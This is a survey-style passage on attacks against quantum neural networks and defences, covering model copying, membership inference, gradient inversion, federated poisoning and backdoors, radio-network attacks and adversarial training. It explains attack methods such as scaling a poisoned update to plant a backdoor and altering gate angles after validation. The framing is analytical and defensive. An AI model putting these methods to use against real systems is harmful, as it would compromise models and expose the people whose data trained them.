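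### Giving away less in each answer

The simplest defence is to return only the most likely label. In Kundu and colleagues' simulations, this reduced the copies' accuracy from 98% to 85% of the victim's on average. For digits, the copy's own accuracy fell from 88.0% to 72.6%. However, customers no longer see how confident the model is, and the service has to compute the label itself. The service in *QuantumLeak* sends raw probabilities and leaves that last step to the customer.

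Kundu and colleagues also tried perturbing the answers by switching at random between two devices, or between two models trained on different devices. Switching devices changed the winning label for 8% to 10% of queries, and switching models changed it for 11% to 16%. Most copies were nearly as accurate as before, except for a copy of the clothing model, which lost about 13% of its accuracy when the service switched between two models. Training tends to average out random errors, so they harm the attacker less than an honest customer who needs one right answer. The owner also has to pay for a second machine, and perhaps a second model.

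A watermark may help a model's owner prove that it was copied, though it can't prevent the copying. Fu and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that the owner train the QNN to give unusual answers to inputs with a secret mark, such as a small square. This is in effect a backdoor planted by the owner. Shrinking the images could nearly erase such a small mark, and an attacker who queries the model with only ordinary images may also get a copy that doesn't respond to it.

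*Adversarial Threats in Quantum Machine Learning* (Ghosh, Kundu and Ghosh, 2025) describes a watermark that adds nothing to the training data. The watermark is the signature that a processor's noise leaves in a model trained on that processor. It might identify a stolen model that was copied whole, including its gate angles, but it is less likely to survive in a copy trained on the model's outputs using a different processor.

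### What the provider sees

An encrypted connection protects a circuit only on its way to the provider. The provider has to decrypt the circuit, because it can't compile it or generate the control pulses without knowing the gates. The provider sees the number of qubits, the order of the gates, every angle and the result of every shot. During training, it can also watch the angles change from step to step.

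A compiler may merge trained angles with data. In the one-qubit model, $R_Y(x)$ followed by $R_Y(\theta)$ becomes a single rotation by x + θ, and the provider can't separate x from θ using one job. But θ is the same in every job, so subtracting the angles of two jobs gives the difference between their inputs. If the provider knows one input, perhaps because it submitted that input itself, it can work out θ and then all the other inputs.

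*The Quantum Imitation Game* reports that, under certain conditions, reverse engineering recovered larger classifiers, with several qubits, with an average error of about 0.01. Upadhyay and Ghosh (2025), in *Quantum Data Breach*, point out that a company selling QNN predictions may itself rent a third party's quantum computer, which exposes its model and training data. The people exposed may therefore not have chosen the provider. Only the steps that run in the company's own software, such as shrinking the images or a final classical layer, stay private.

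### Hiding the circuit from the people who run it

*The Quantum Imitation Game* proposes adding dummy rotation gates with fixed angles. For a classifier with two qubits and three layers, adding two dummy qubits and two extra layers made reverse engineering take about 1.76 times as much work and reduced performance by less than 9%. That is little protection, since an attack that took an hour would take an hour and three-quarters.

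A model's owner can hide its true circuit from an outside compiler by adding dummy SWAP gates before compilation and removing them afterwards. The compiler may then optimise the true circuit less well, because it works on the altered version. The company that runs the processor still receives the true circuit. Fu and colleagues list dummy SWAPs among possible defences against QuantumLeak, but that attack uses only the circuit's answers, so hiding the circuit can't stop it.

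Debus and colleagues also mention dividing a model among several providers so that none of them sees all of it. This protects the model only if the providers don't share what they know. If the owner cuts a single circuit into pieces, the owner must also reproduce the effect of the entangling gates between them, which standard methods do by combining results from many variants of each piece. Each CNOT gate cut this way multiplies the shots needed by about nine, so cutting five would take roughly 59,000 times as many.

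Blind quantum computing, which Debus and colleagues list as another possible defence, lets a server run a computation without learning what it is. In the standard protocol, the customer prepares single qubits, each rotated by a random angle α, and sends them to the server. The server entangles them in a pattern that depends only on the size of the computation. It then measures the qubits one after another, and the measurement angles determine what the machine computes. When a step requires the angle φ, the customer asks for

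$$\delta = \phi + \alpha + \pi r,$$

where r is a random bit. The server knows δ but not α, so the angles it receives look random. The bit r decides whether the customer should flip the result, which hides the results too. The server learns only an upper limit on the size of the computation.

Blind quantum computing would hide the input, the trained angles and the answer from the provider. But the customer would need equipment to prepare qubits and a link that can carry them, rather than an ordinary online account. The server uses up several qubits for each gate. The original protocol allows only multiples of π/4, so the customer would have to approximate most trained angles with sequences of several gates. Blind computing for QNNs is still a proposal and not yet practical. It also wouldn't stop a QNN's own users from copying the model through queries.

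### Was this record in the training data?

Models often make predictions with higher confidence on examples they were trained on than on new ones. In a membership inference attack, an attacker uses this difference to infer whether a particular record was in the training data. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, learning that someone's record was in the training data would reveal their diagnosis.

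Su, He and colleagues (2025), in *From membership privacy leakage to Quantum Machine Unlearning*, tested the attack on a plain QNN and on a hybrid with a classical layer after the measurement. They queried each model with records they knew to be in or out of the training set, then trained a second model to tell the two groups apart. The second model used the averages of Z, the class scores and probabilities, and the loss where the true label was known. Both QNNs leaked membership, in noiseless simulation and on a cloud-based superconducting processor. A real attacker would first need some records known to be in the training set.

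Fewer shots made the attack less reliable, with only a small loss of accuracy. Su and colleagues therefore recommend many shots for training and few for answering queries. However, they allowed the attacker only one query per record. Repeating a 100-shot query 100 times reduces the statistical error from 0.1 to 0.01, the same as one query with 10,000 shots. A service could return a stored answer when it receives the same input again, but an attacker could get round this by changing the input very slightly each time.

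If someone withdraws their data, the model's owner can also try machine unlearning, which means removing the data's influence without retraining the model from scratch. The three methods that Su and colleagues tested removed the influence of the withdrawn data and kept the model's accuracy on the rest. Unlearning doesn't protect people whose records stay in the training set.

*Efficient Privacy-Preserving Training of Quantum Neural Networks by Using Mixed States* (2025) combines many records into one mixed quantum state. In an equal mixture of B records, replacing one record changes the state by a trace distance of at most 1/B. If two mixtures of 50 records differ in one record, someone given a single copy of one of them could identify which it was at most 51% of the time, though more copies would make this easier. The circuit also returns only the average output for the mixture, so training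 can't use information about which records the model gets wrong.

*Black-Box Auditing of Quantum Model* (2025) proposes planting known records, called canaries, in the training data and then testing for them through queries to measure how much the trained model leaks.

### Rebuilding records from gradients

In federated learning, participants keep their records and send a server only the gradients they compute from them. The gradients can still give the records away. Kumar, Heredge and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive variational quantum circuits provide inherent privacy in federated learning*, show this for a classical layer that multiplies each feature $x_i$ by a weight $w_{ij}$ and adds a bias $b_j$. When a participant trains on one record,

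$$\frac{\partial L/\partial w_{ij}}{\partial L/\partial b_j} = x_i,$$

provided the bias gradient isn't zero. The server gets each feature by a single division.

A QNN's gradients are much more complicated functions of the features. Kumar and colleagues consider encoding each feature in m qubits so that the number of frequencies grows exponentially with m. The highest frequency is $(5^m-1)/2$, which is 2 for one qubit per feature, 62 for three and 1,562 for five. A server can still guess a record, compute its gradients and adjust the guess until they match the ones it received. But Kumar and colleagues argue from numerical tests that the number of false solutions where this search gets stuck grows exponentially with m.

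*A Numerical Gradient Inversion Attack in Variational Quantum Neural-Networks* (Papadopoulos, Eloul and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that avoided such false solutions in small QNNs. (Kumar and Eloul worked on both papers.) The attack starts from a random guess and measures how the mismatch between the two sets of gradients changes on either side of that guess. It averages this slope over several distances to smooth out small ripples, and shortens the distances when progress slows. A Kalman filter, which combines a prediction with a new measurement, then corrects each step.

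The attack was tested in simulation on artificial data, digits and credit-card fraud records, and it needed no labels. An attempt counted as successful if the mean squared error of the recovered features was at most 0.005. With two qubits, all ten attempts succeeded. With six qubits, 40% to 50% succeeded, or 70% to 80% with the Kalman filter. A server can retry from a different initial guess, and it can recognise a successful attempt because the mismatch falls almost to zero. If each attempt independently has a 70% chance of success, at least one of three will succeed in 97% of cases.

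Combining records into batches makes the attack harder, because the server has to find more unknowns from the same number of gradients. In one small entangled model, the attack recovered batches of two or three records but failed on larger ones. Papadopoulos and colleagues don't consider larger batches a sufficient defence because they hurt training. On the artificial data, accuracy was 93% with batches of five and 71% with batches of 60. By these figures, though, batches of five would have stopped the attack on this model with only a modest loss of accuracy. A model with more trainable angles would give the server more equations and might let it recover larger batches.

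*Does the Readout Bypass Leak the Input?* (2026) attacked six-qubit models trained on measurements of wines and breast tumours. Each circuit received only the first six features of a record. In the purely quantum models, the attack recovered those six to within about 0.2% of their range but reconstructed the whole record poorly. Some hybrid models also pass the raw features to a classical layer, which is enough to expose those features whatever the circuit does.

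### When a complicated circuit protects the data

These attacks don't refute Kumar and colleagues' argument, because Papadopoulos and colleagues used one qubit per feature, the case in which Kumar and colleagues claim the least protection. But models with the protection described in the argument may be impossible to train. Kumar and colleagues use at least $4^N$ trainable angles for N qubits to keep training from getting stuck, so a model with six features and three qubits per feature would need 18 qubits and about 69 billion angles or more.

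Another attack relies on an observation by Kumar and colleagues that the gradients, though complicated functions of the features, can be written as linear equations in the encoded quantum state. If a participant uses the same record in several rounds, $4^N$ gradients per round could give the server enough equations to solve for the whole state. For a simple encoding that rotates each qubit separately, the server can then easily recover the features. The server's work grows exponentially with N, but so does the participant's work in computing the gradients. The server may therefore be able to invert any circuit small enough for participants to train this way.

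### Adding noise with a guarantee

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect what an attacker sees. Sedrakyan, Grosshans and Kashefi (2026), in *Private training in quantum machine learning*, apply the usual definition to QNNs. A randomised training procedure $\mathcal{M}$ is (ε, δ)-private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record and any set S of possible results,

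$$\Pr[\mathcal{M}(D)\in S] \le e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{M}(D')\in S] + \delta.$$

Here ε measures privacy loss, not a change to an input. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, including someone's record can make a result at most 2.7 times as likely.

The standard method for differentially private training computes a gradient for each record, shortens any gradient longer than a maximum length C, adds up the gradients and then adds random noise. For a single step with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the noise on each angle needs a standard deviation of about 4.8C. That is enough to hide the gradient of one record, but averaging over 100 records reduces the noise to 0.048C. More training steps use up more of the privacy budget.

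The protection also depends on who adds the noise. If the server adds it, the noise protects the training records from outsiders who use the finished model, but the server has already seen the gradients. To protect their records from the server as well, participants must add noise before sending their gradients, which usually reduces accuracy more. Neither method prevents someone from copying the model.

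QNNs may lose less accuracy than classical networks when differentially private training shortens their gradients. Their measured outputs lie between -1 and 1, which limits the slopes computed with the parameter-shift rule, and therefore the length of the gradient. In simulations on artificial data and images, Sedrakyan and colleagues found that QNNs could stay more accurate than comparable classical models under the same privacy settings. *Q-ShiftDP* (Ngo, Hoang-Xuan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same limit to build differential privacy into the parameter-shift rule.

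Sedrakyan and colleagues conclude that a quantum computer's shot noise and hardware noise may slightly help accuracy in private training but can't replace the noise added for privacy in practice. Shot noise depends on the data, and it vanishes when every shot gives the same result.

Tests on fraud data by Papadopoulos and colleagues show that a QNN isn't necessarily more private than a classical network. Without added noise, their QNN was 78% accurate, and the attack recovered its records with a mean squared error below 0.003. A small classical network with enough noise to raise that error as high as 0.017 was still 79% accurate.

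## What changes when models are trained or used across a network?

The noise that participants add to their gradients hides their records from a server that tries to infer them, but it doesn't stop a participant from sending false updates. Networks also create other ways to attack a QNN. Anyone can transmit signals to a QNN that analyses radio traffic, and an attacker may replace quantum states as they travel over a link.

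### One dishonest participant

In each round of federated learning, the server sends the current parameters θ to K participants, and participant k returns the change $\Delta\theta_k$ from local training. The usual rule, federated averaging, adds the weighted average of these changes:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,\Delta\theta_k, \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1.$$

The server never sees the data, so it can't check whether an update came from honest training.

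Suppose 20 participants with equal weights train one gate angle, and 19 honest ones each want to raise it by 0.10. If the last participant sends −3.9, the average is (1.9 − 3.9)/20 = −0.10, so the angle falls by 0.10 instead of rising. If the server rejects updates larger than 0.10 in magnitude, the attacker can send at most −0.10, and the average is still 0.09. Taking the median instead of the average would give 0.10.

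Gate angles also have a natural limit, because adding a full turn to a plain rotation gate's angle doesn't change its effect, so the server can cap every angle's update at half a turn, or π, without ruling out any model. One participant among 20 could still shift the average by 0.16 radians, which is more than the change from honest participants. Classical layers and the trainable weights on re-uploaded features have no such limit.

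To plant a backdoor, the attacker first trains a private copy of the model to respond to a trigger. Near the end of training, updates from honest participants are close to zero, so the attacker can multiply the difference between the private copy and the joint model by 20 and send the result as its update. After averaging, the joint model is almost identical to the attacker's copy, including the backdoor.

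### Tests on federated QNNs

In *Can Quantum Federated Learning Withstand Circuit-Level Backdoors?*, Mathur, Ruknuddin and Gupta (2026) simulated 20 participants who trained hybrid QNNs for 100 rounds. The model for MNIST digits had five qubits, and the one for small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) had nine. Participants held different mixtures of classes. In most rounds, a dishonest participant trained with an altered circuit and then disguised the resulting update so that its size looked normal. This participant didn't need access to the others' data or knowledge of how the server combined the updates.

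The table shows accuracy on digits, in percent, when the server used plain averaging. Each column is a different alteration to the circuit.

| Dishonest participants | Phase flip | Rotation | Bit flip | Sign flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.7 | 92.7 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| 1 of 20 | 41.0 | 55.6 | 49.2 | 72.5 |
| 2 of 20 | 74.6 | 44.5 | 76.1 | 73.1 |
| 4 of 20 | 73.7 | 65.5 | 78.4 | 88.4 |
| 10 of 20 | 72.9 | 67.6 | 46.2 | 63.4 |

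On the photographs, one dishonest participant cut accuracy from 70% to between 35% and 59%.

Oddly, one attacker did more harm on average than ten. Mathur and colleagues partly attribute this to the uneven division of the data, which could make some participants more influential than others. They also say that robust aggregation rules can switch abruptly between participants, but these runs used plain averaging. Each result is an average of five runs, and the source table doesn't show how much the runs differed.

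The size of the damage is also hard to explain. An update of normal size from one participant in 20 can move the average by only a twentieth of that size per round. The effect could build up over 100 rounds, but the honest participants would keep correcting it. The paper's theorem on lost accuracy doesn't explain the damage either, because it relies on an upper limit on how far the outputs can move, which shows only that some answers could change.

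In the printed formulas for the altered circuits, the phase flip and the sign flip come after the trainable circuit and change only the phases of the amplitudes, which a Z measurement can't detect. Yet the phase flip was the most damaging attack with a single participant. Either the simulated circuits differed from the formulas, or the harm came from other parts of the attack, such as the disguised updates. Testing an honest circuit with a disguised update would help distinguish these explanations.

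Mathur and colleagues call their attacks backdoors, but they report how much accuracy the model lost, not how often a trigger produced the attacker's chosen label. Their results are therefore evidence that the attacks can sabotage a model. Whether someone can plant a working backdoor in a federated QNN while keeping its accuracy high remains to be tested.

### Choosing which updates to trust

Robust aggregation rules are meant to limit the influence of suspicious updates. Krum keeps only the update closest to its nearest neighbours, and Multi-Krum averages several such updates. FoolsGold gives less weight to participants whose updates are unusually similar, since those participants may be working together. Mud-HoG checks each participant's past gradients for suspicious patterns, and FLGuardian screens updates for signs of poisoning.

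The next table gives accuracy in percent. Accuracies under attack are averages over all four attacks and every number of attackers tested. The row for plain averaging was calculated the same way from Mathur and colleagues' individual results.

| Rule | Digits, no attack | Digits, attacked | Photographs, no attack | Photographs, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 92.7 | 67.8 | 70.2 | 56.1 |
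| Multi-Krum | 85.0 | 69.8 | 67.8 | 48.6 |
| Mud-HoG | 91.8 | 69.1 | 71.2 | 50.7 |
| FoolsGold | 89.2 | 67.0 | 69.9 | 49.9 |
| FLGuardian | 76.5 | 55.2 | 63.3 | 39.4 |

On digits, the best robust rule was only two percentage points better than plain averaging under attack, and on photographs, every rule in the table was worse. Mathur and colleagues say the rules reduce the damage in many cases, and some individual results support this. With four attackers on digits, Multi-Krum raised accuracy from 74% to 83% against the phase flip and from 66% to 76% against the rotation, but lowered it from 88% to 64% against the sign flip.

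Krum's accuracy on digits barely fell under attack, from 48% to 47%, but only because it was so low to begin with. Krum uses one participant's update and discards the other 19, and no single update represents all participants when they hold different mixtures of digits. Because participants' data can differ in this way, any rule that favours typical updates can also misclassify an honest participant with unusual data as an attacker.

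*Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning via QUBO-Based Client Selection on Quantum Annealers* (Ferenczi, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that chooses the group of participants whose updates lie closest together, instead of scoring each participant separately. It uses a quantum annealer, a machine built to search for good combinations. With 15 participants, the method detected one well-disguised attack with 95% accuracy, compared with 81% for Multi-Krum. But 15 participants can form at most 6,435 groups of a given size, few enough for an ordinary computer to check them all, so the advantage probably comes from comparing whole groups rather than from the annealer. The quality of the results fell as the number of participants grew, and the experiments didn't test QNNs.

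Privacy makes dishonest participants harder to find. The server needs individual updates to spot an unusual one, but those same updates can reveal a participant's records through gradient inversion. Quantum secure aggregation hides them by giving each participant one qubit of a shared entangled state. Each participant k adds a phase $\varphi_k$ that encodes its update, which produces

$$\frac{|00\cdots0\rangle + e^{i(\varphi_1+\cdots+\varphi_K)}|11\cdots1\rangle}{\sqrt2}.$$

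The server can measure only the sum of the phases, not individual contributions, so it can't tell which participant sent a harmful update. Large entangled states of this kind are also very sensitive to noise.

*CQSA* (2026) proposes randomly dividing the participants into small clusters, each with its own entangled state, and comparing the cluster totals. In the earlier example with one angle, a cluster containing three honest participants and the attacker who sent −3.9 would have an average of −0.9, while the other clusters would average 0.10. The server could then discard the suspicious cluster, but it would also lose three honest updates. Smaller clusters make an attacker easier to detect and waste fewer honest updates, but they give each participant less privacy because each total combines fewer updates.

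### QNNs inside a radio network

Researchers have proposed QNNs for recognising radio signals, detecting intruders and malware, and allocating radio spectrum. Many of these proposals concern open radio access networks (O-RAN), which split a mobile base station into parts from different suppliers and let third-party programs, called xApps, help run it. Ngo, Raveendranathan and colleagues warn in *Quantum-Based Solutions for Security Enhancement in Open Radio Access Networks* (2026) that this openness gives attackers more ways in.

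An attacker may need only a transmitter to attack a model on a wireless network. *Unmasking Vulnerabilities Adversarial Attacks against DRL based Resource Allocation in O RAN* describes an attack on a classical model that assigns spectrum, in which the attacker broadcasts false requests and noise. The network measures these signals and passes the data to the model, as it would to a QNN in the same position. But the attacker can't set each input value exactly, because distance, reflections and other people's transmissions also affect what the network measures. Most attacks on QNNs assume exact control over every input value, so they would be less reliable over the air.

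A malicious xApp could attack from inside the network. Ngo and colleagues describe one that keeps subscribing to measurements until the network's routing table directs another program's messages to it. A QNN that relied on those messages would miss real measurements, even if nobody had tampered with the model. An xApp with too many permissions could do much more, including changing network settings directly.

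*Q-Poison* (2025), by Ergu, Nguyen and colleagues, presents an attack on a hybrid QNN that classifies interference in an open radio access network. According to a survey by Razavi-Far and colleagues, the attacker secretly changes the angles of the model's quantum gates before it goes into use. Accuracy stays normal during training and validation, but the model then misclassifies inputs in the test phase. The survey's summary of the attack gives no figure for the loss of accuracy.

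The attack requires write access to the model, which an insider, a supplier or someone who has broken into the model store might have. The attacker doesn't have to alter any radio signals. In the one-qubit model introduced at the start, changing the trained angle θ from 0 to 0.2 moves the boundary from 1.571 to 1.371. Every input between those values changes class, including the one at 1.4. If the attacker makes this change after validation, retesting the deployed copy on known examples could reveal it, provided some of them fall in the affected range.

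If an intrusion detector keeps learning from live traffic, an attacker can poison its training data by using the network. Ngo and colleagues suggest using other detectors to remove unusual data before training, but they acknowledge that cleaning a continuous stream is difficult. An attacker could also change their traffic slowly enough that each day's data looks normal.

### The claims for 6G

In *Quantum Machine Learning for 6G Network Intelligence and Adversarial Threats*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues expect quantum models to help run sixth-generation (6G) mobile networks and the "digital twins" of factories and cities connected to those networks. They warn that attacks on such models could lead to defective products, unsafe aircraft designs or blackouts.

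The main experiment is much smaller, using a four-qubit model to assign spectrum to users based on 16 measured features, such as signal strength and error rates. The attacker had white-box access, inserted a Trojan gate and added perturbations calculated from the model's gradients. The amount of data users received fell by up to 46%. In preliminary tests on quantum classifiers, perturbations caused errors in more than 30% of cases.

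The experiment shows that someone with full control over a small model can make it perform badly. It alters both the circuit and the inputs, so it can't show how much damage someone with only a radio transmitter could do. Nguyen and colleagues give no perturbation budget and don't name a quantum processor that ran the spectrum model. They acknowledge that noise and gate errors limit such attacks on real quantum computers. Two of the researchers, Van-Linh Nguyen and Ren-Hung Hwang, also worked on *Q-Poison*, so the two papers aren't independent evidence.

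The expected benefits are uncertain too. Nguyen and colleagues say that a quantum computer with N qubits can process up to $2^N$ calculations at once. But measuring those qubits gives only N bits each time, and a speed-up depends on an algorithm that makes the useful answer likely to appear. They also mention exponential speed-ups in search, but the best-known quantum search method needs about 800 steps to search a million unsorted items, which is a large saving but not an exponential one.

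Speed would be a problem for QNNs on some current machines. The part of an open radio network that runs xApps must respond within about 10 milliseconds to one second. In the kill-chain paper's model of a trapped-ion machine, the two-qubit gates of a four-qubit classifier take about 3.2 milliseconds per shot, so 1,000 shots would take more than three seconds. Superconducting processors run gates much faster, but the network would still have to send the data to the processor and wait for access.

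*Quantum-Augmented AI/ML for O-RAN* (Le, Le and Shetty, 2025) reports near-perfect accuracy for a hybrid intrusion detector and describes it as ready for scalable deployment. High accuracy alone doesn't show that a detector is ready to deploy. If one event in 10,000 is an attack, and a detector is right 99% of the time on both attacks and normal events, only about one alarm in 100 is real. Accuracy on ordinary test data also doesn't show how well the detector would work against someone trying to evade it.

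Ngo and colleagues put production use of quantum machine learning at potentially seven or more years away, which they call a planning horizon rather than a prediction. They recommend running quantum detectors alongside classical ones until then, and comparing the two on accuracy, false alarms, delay, energy use and resistance to poisoning.

Neither Nguyen and colleagues nor Ngo and colleagues report an attack on a deployed QNN in their accounts of network threats. The attacks that Razavi-Far and colleagues describe come from simulations and research experiments. The lack of recorded attacks is weak evidence that a deployed QNN would be safe, because there are hardly any to attack and a victim might mistake an attack for device noise or keep it secret.

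### Quantum states in transit

Most QNN users send ordinary numbers to a provider, so there is no quantum state to intercept. There would be one if the data were already quantum, such as the output of a quantum sensor or another quantum computer. Liao and colleagues consider an untrusted sender or interceptor who either alters every copy of a state or replaces some of the copies.

The no-cloning theorem doesn't prevent this, because an interceptor can replace a state without copying it. Suppose a two-class QNN gives an output of y for the original state and y′ for the replacement. If the interceptor replaces a fraction p of the copies, the average output becomes

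$$(1-p)\,y + p\,y'.$$

An interceptor who knows the model can choose a replacement with y′ = −1. A positive y then turns negative when p exceeds y/(1 + y). For y = 0.5, the interceptor has to replace just over a third of the copies, and for y = 0.170, about 15%.

The receiver can easily detect this attack if they know what state to expect and can run its preparation circuit backwards. On a noiseless machine, the reversed circuit returns every honest copy to all zeros. When y = 0.5, a replacement with an output of −1 gives all zeros at most a quarter of the time. If a third of the copies are replaced, at least a quarter of tests fail on average, and testing 20 copies at random detects the attack with at least 99.7% probability.

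Altering every copy slightly is harder to detect. The smallest such change that flips an output of 0.5 has a trace distance of 0.259. Each altered copy fails the test only 6.7% of the time, so the receiver needs about 44 tests to have a 95% chance of detecting the change. Noise in real devices also causes some failures, so the receiver would need more tests to distinguish an attack from noise.

Liu and Wittek study a receiver who has a mathematical description of the state but can't prepare it, and so can't run the preparation backwards. The receiver orders copies from someone untrustworthy and uses some of them to estimate their fidelity to the expected state. Estimating the fidelity to within η, with a failure probability of Δ, takes at least $1/(\Delta\eta^2)$ copies. Liu and Wittek calculate that η must be smaller than $g/d^2$ to keep the adversarial risk below R. Their Theorem 2a follows:

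$$N_{\text{state}} \ge \frac{d^4}{g^2\Delta}, \qquad g = 2\ln\!\left(\frac{2}{\mu(1-R)}\right).$$

If the classifier's error rate without an attack (μ) is 1%, R = 0.5 and Δ = 5%, checking a 10-qubit state takes at least 150 billion copies, or nearly five years at 1,000 copies a second. Each extra qubit multiplies the number of copies by 16. Liu and Wittek conclude that the resources needed for checking could cancel out any exponential speed-up from using a quantum classifier.

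Theorem 2b gives the same limit when the receiver trusts the input states but not the person who built the circuit, so the receiver has to run the circuit at least that many times to check it. This is closer to the position of someone who rents a quantum processor, but the theorem again assumes random inputs.

These numbers are too high even for random states, because they depend on the mistaken conversion between unitaries and states described earlier. With the correct conversion, η must be less than g/d, and the minimum number of copies grows as $d^2$ instead of $d^4$. The 10-qubit check then takes about 150,000 copies, and the check reaches 150 billion only at 20 qubits. The number of copies still grows exponentially with the number of qubits.

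The more important limit is the assumption that states are random, since random states lie extremely close to the decision boundary because of concentration of measure. If the expected state has a clear output of 0.5, Dowling and colleagues' guarantee allows a trace distance of up to 0.25 for any number of qubits. By the same formula, about 20,000 copies are then enough for the required precision. Liu and Wittek note that the formula includes only one copy per quantity the receiver measures, so the real number may be higher. The number could still grow with the number of qubits for states that are hard to measure, but not because the classifier becomes more fragile.

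None of these checks work if the receiver doesn't know what state to expect, as with readings from a quantum sensor. The sender can instead hide known test states among the data and reveal their positions once everything has arrived. An interceptor who can't tell tests from data will probably disturb some of the tests. This method requires extra transmissions and doesn't protect against a dishonest sender.

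Evidence for interception attacks on QNNs is so far theoretical. Nguyen and colleagues' examples of interception come from quantum key distribution, where attackers have, for instance, used bright light to blind a receiver's detectors. Ren and colleagues did fool a QNN with altered quantum data on a real chip, but they prepared and classified the states on the same processor.

### What cryptography protects

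A large enough quantum computer could also break RSA and elliptic-curve encryption, which ordinary networks widely use. Attackers can record encrypted traffic now to decrypt later. Federated updates are worth recording for them, because someone who decrypts the updates in ten years could still try to reconstruct medical or financial records from the gradients.

Post-quantum cryptography runs on ordinary computers and is designed to resist such attacks. The US standards body NIST published two of the main standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, in 2024. ML-KEM lets two parties agree on a secret key over an open network, which they can then use to encrypt their traffic. ML-DSA provides digital signatures, which show who signed a file and whether it has changed since.

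A signature verifies who sent an update and that it arrived unchanged, but not that the update is harmless. A participant can therefore sign a poisoned update and still pass the server's check. Encryption likewise doesn't protect against a misleading radio signal, because the network measures the signal before encrypting anything.

| Attack | Do encryption and signatures stop it? |
|---|---|
| An outsider reads or changes federated updates on the way | Yes |
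| A registered participant sends a harmful update | No, though a signature shows who sent it |
| Someone changes a model's gate angles after validation | Yes, if the device checks a signature made at validation |
| A supplier signs a model that already has a backdoor | No |
| Someone transmits a crafted radio signal | No |
| Someone replaces quantum states on the link | No, because these signatures cover only classical data |

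Authentication can still make dishonest participation harder. If anyone can join under any number of names, one attacker can pose as enough participants to outvote the honest ones, even when the server uses a median. Tying each identity to a verified organisation limits an attacker to one vote and lets the server exclude them later. But the server must first identify the harmful update, which secure aggregation may prevent.

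Signatures also add to the traffic. An ML-DSA signature at the middle security level is 3,309 bytes. An update to a QNN with 1,536 trainable parameters, at four bytes each, is 6,144 bytes, so signing it makes the message about 54% larger. The added size matters little for one update per round. For radio programs that exchange many short messages under tight time limits, Ngo and colleagues recommend using post-quantum methods to set up a connection, then switching to faster conventional encryption with a shared key.

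Quantum key distribution, another way to share a secret key, sends quantum states over a link and can reveal eavesdropping because measuring the states disturbs them. It needs special equipment and suitable optical connections, and it doesn't by itself prove who is at the other end. Ngo and colleagues therefore recommend post-quantum cryptography for every connection in an open radio network, and quantum key distribution only as extra protection on selected optical links. They also suggest quantum key distribution as a defence against poisoning, but it can only stop outsiders from changing training data in transit, not a participant or sensor from sending false data.

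## Which defences make a model harder to fool, and at what cost?

A signature can show who sent an input, but the model can still misclassify it. Defences against adversarial examples change how the model is trained, how it processes inputs, or when users accept its answers, but only some come with a proof of robustness.

### Training on attacked inputs

Adversarial training runs an attack inside the training loop. The optimiser no longer minimises the loss on the original examples, but on the worst allowed version of each one:

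$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_p\le\epsilon} L\big(h(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),\,y_i\big).$$

For each batch, the defender attacks the current model (the inner maximum) and then updates θ using the altered inputs and their correct labels (the outer minimum). Finding the exact maximum is usually too hard, so the defender approximates it with a fixed number of PGD steps.

This loop adds a lot of computation, as *Efficient Quantum Algorithm for Robust Training* (2026) explains for classical models. Ordinary training of Wendlinger and Tscharke's tutorial model would take about 1.2 billion shots on a quantum device. Ten PGD steps per image would raise that to about 13.5 billion. At 1,000 shots a second, training would take five months instead of two weeks. The mix of clean and adversarial data also matters. *Adversarial Robustness in Fake Quantum Simulators* (2026) compares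 replacing 10% of the training samples with adversarial ones to keeping all the originals and adding an equal number of adversarial samples, which doubles the training set.

Adversarial training doesn't guarantee robustness to attacks that weren't used in training. Andrews, Sanjaya and Mishra (2026) warn in *Defending Quantum Classifiers against Adversarial Perturbations through Quantum Autoencoders* that it can overfit to one type of attack. One cause is using a weak attack during training. In the earlier example with output cos(10x), FGSM with ε = 0.5 overshot and produced an input that the model classified correctly with even more confidence. A defender training on that input would have no error to correct, even though a change of only 0.1 flips the model's answer.

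The protection a model gains from adversarial training also depends on the norm used to limit the changes. If a defender trains a model against changes of up to 0.1 in each of 256 pixels, the training can include changes with a Euclidean length of 1.6, but it never includes a change of 0.5 to a single pixel.

The strongest evidence for adversarial training comes from mostly classical networks. In *QShield*, adversarially trained classical networks kept 38 to 87 percentage points more accuracy under attack than the hybrid network with added noise. In another test, which changed colour photographs by up to 8/255 per pixel, an adversarially trained network kept 44.9% accuracy. It kept 45.8% with an extra quantum circuit and 45.5% with a classical substitute for that circuit. These differences are too small to show a quantum benefit.

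### Limiting how fast the output can change

A defender can also limit how much any small change to the input can affect the output. A Lipschitz bound is a number Λ for which

$$|f(x)-f(x')| \le \Lambda\,\|x-x'\|_2$$

holds for every pair of inputs. Suppose the circuit's gates have the form $e^{-i(w_j\cdot x+\theta_j)H_j}$, where $w_j$ lists the weights on the features and the matrix $H_j$ sets the type of gate. Then one valid bound is

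$$\Lambda = 2\|M\|\sum_j \|w_j\|\,\|H_j\|.$$

Here $\|M\|$ and $\|H_j\|$ are the largest absolute eigenvalues of the measured quantity $M$ and of $H_j$, and $\|w_j\|$ is the Euclidean length of the weight vector $w_j$. A change δ in the input alters gate j by at most $\|w_j\|\|H_j\|\|\delta\|$, and in the worst case the changes across gates add up. The factor of 2 arises because the circuit appears on both sides of $M$ in the formula for the output.

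For a rotation $R_Y(wx)$, $\|H\| = 1/2$, and for a Z measurement, $\|M\| = 1$, so each rotation adds $|w|$ to the bound. The one-qubit model with output $\cos x$ has $\Lambda = 1$, which is also its steepest slope. At $x = 1.4$ the output is 0.170, so the bound guarantees that no change to $x$ smaller than 0.170 can alter the predicted class. Dowling and colleagues' Theorem 1 gives the same result.

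The bound can also be far too loose. Two successive Y rotations with weights 2 and −1.5 give Λ = 3.5, but they partly cancel, so the output is cos(0.5x), whose slope never exceeds 0.5.

Lipschitz regularisation adds a penalty such as $\lambda\sum_j\|w_j\|^2\|H_j\|^2$ to the training loss, where λ sets its strength. This works only if training can adjust the weights $w_j$ on the data, because a fixed encoding also fixes the Lipschitz bound Λ.

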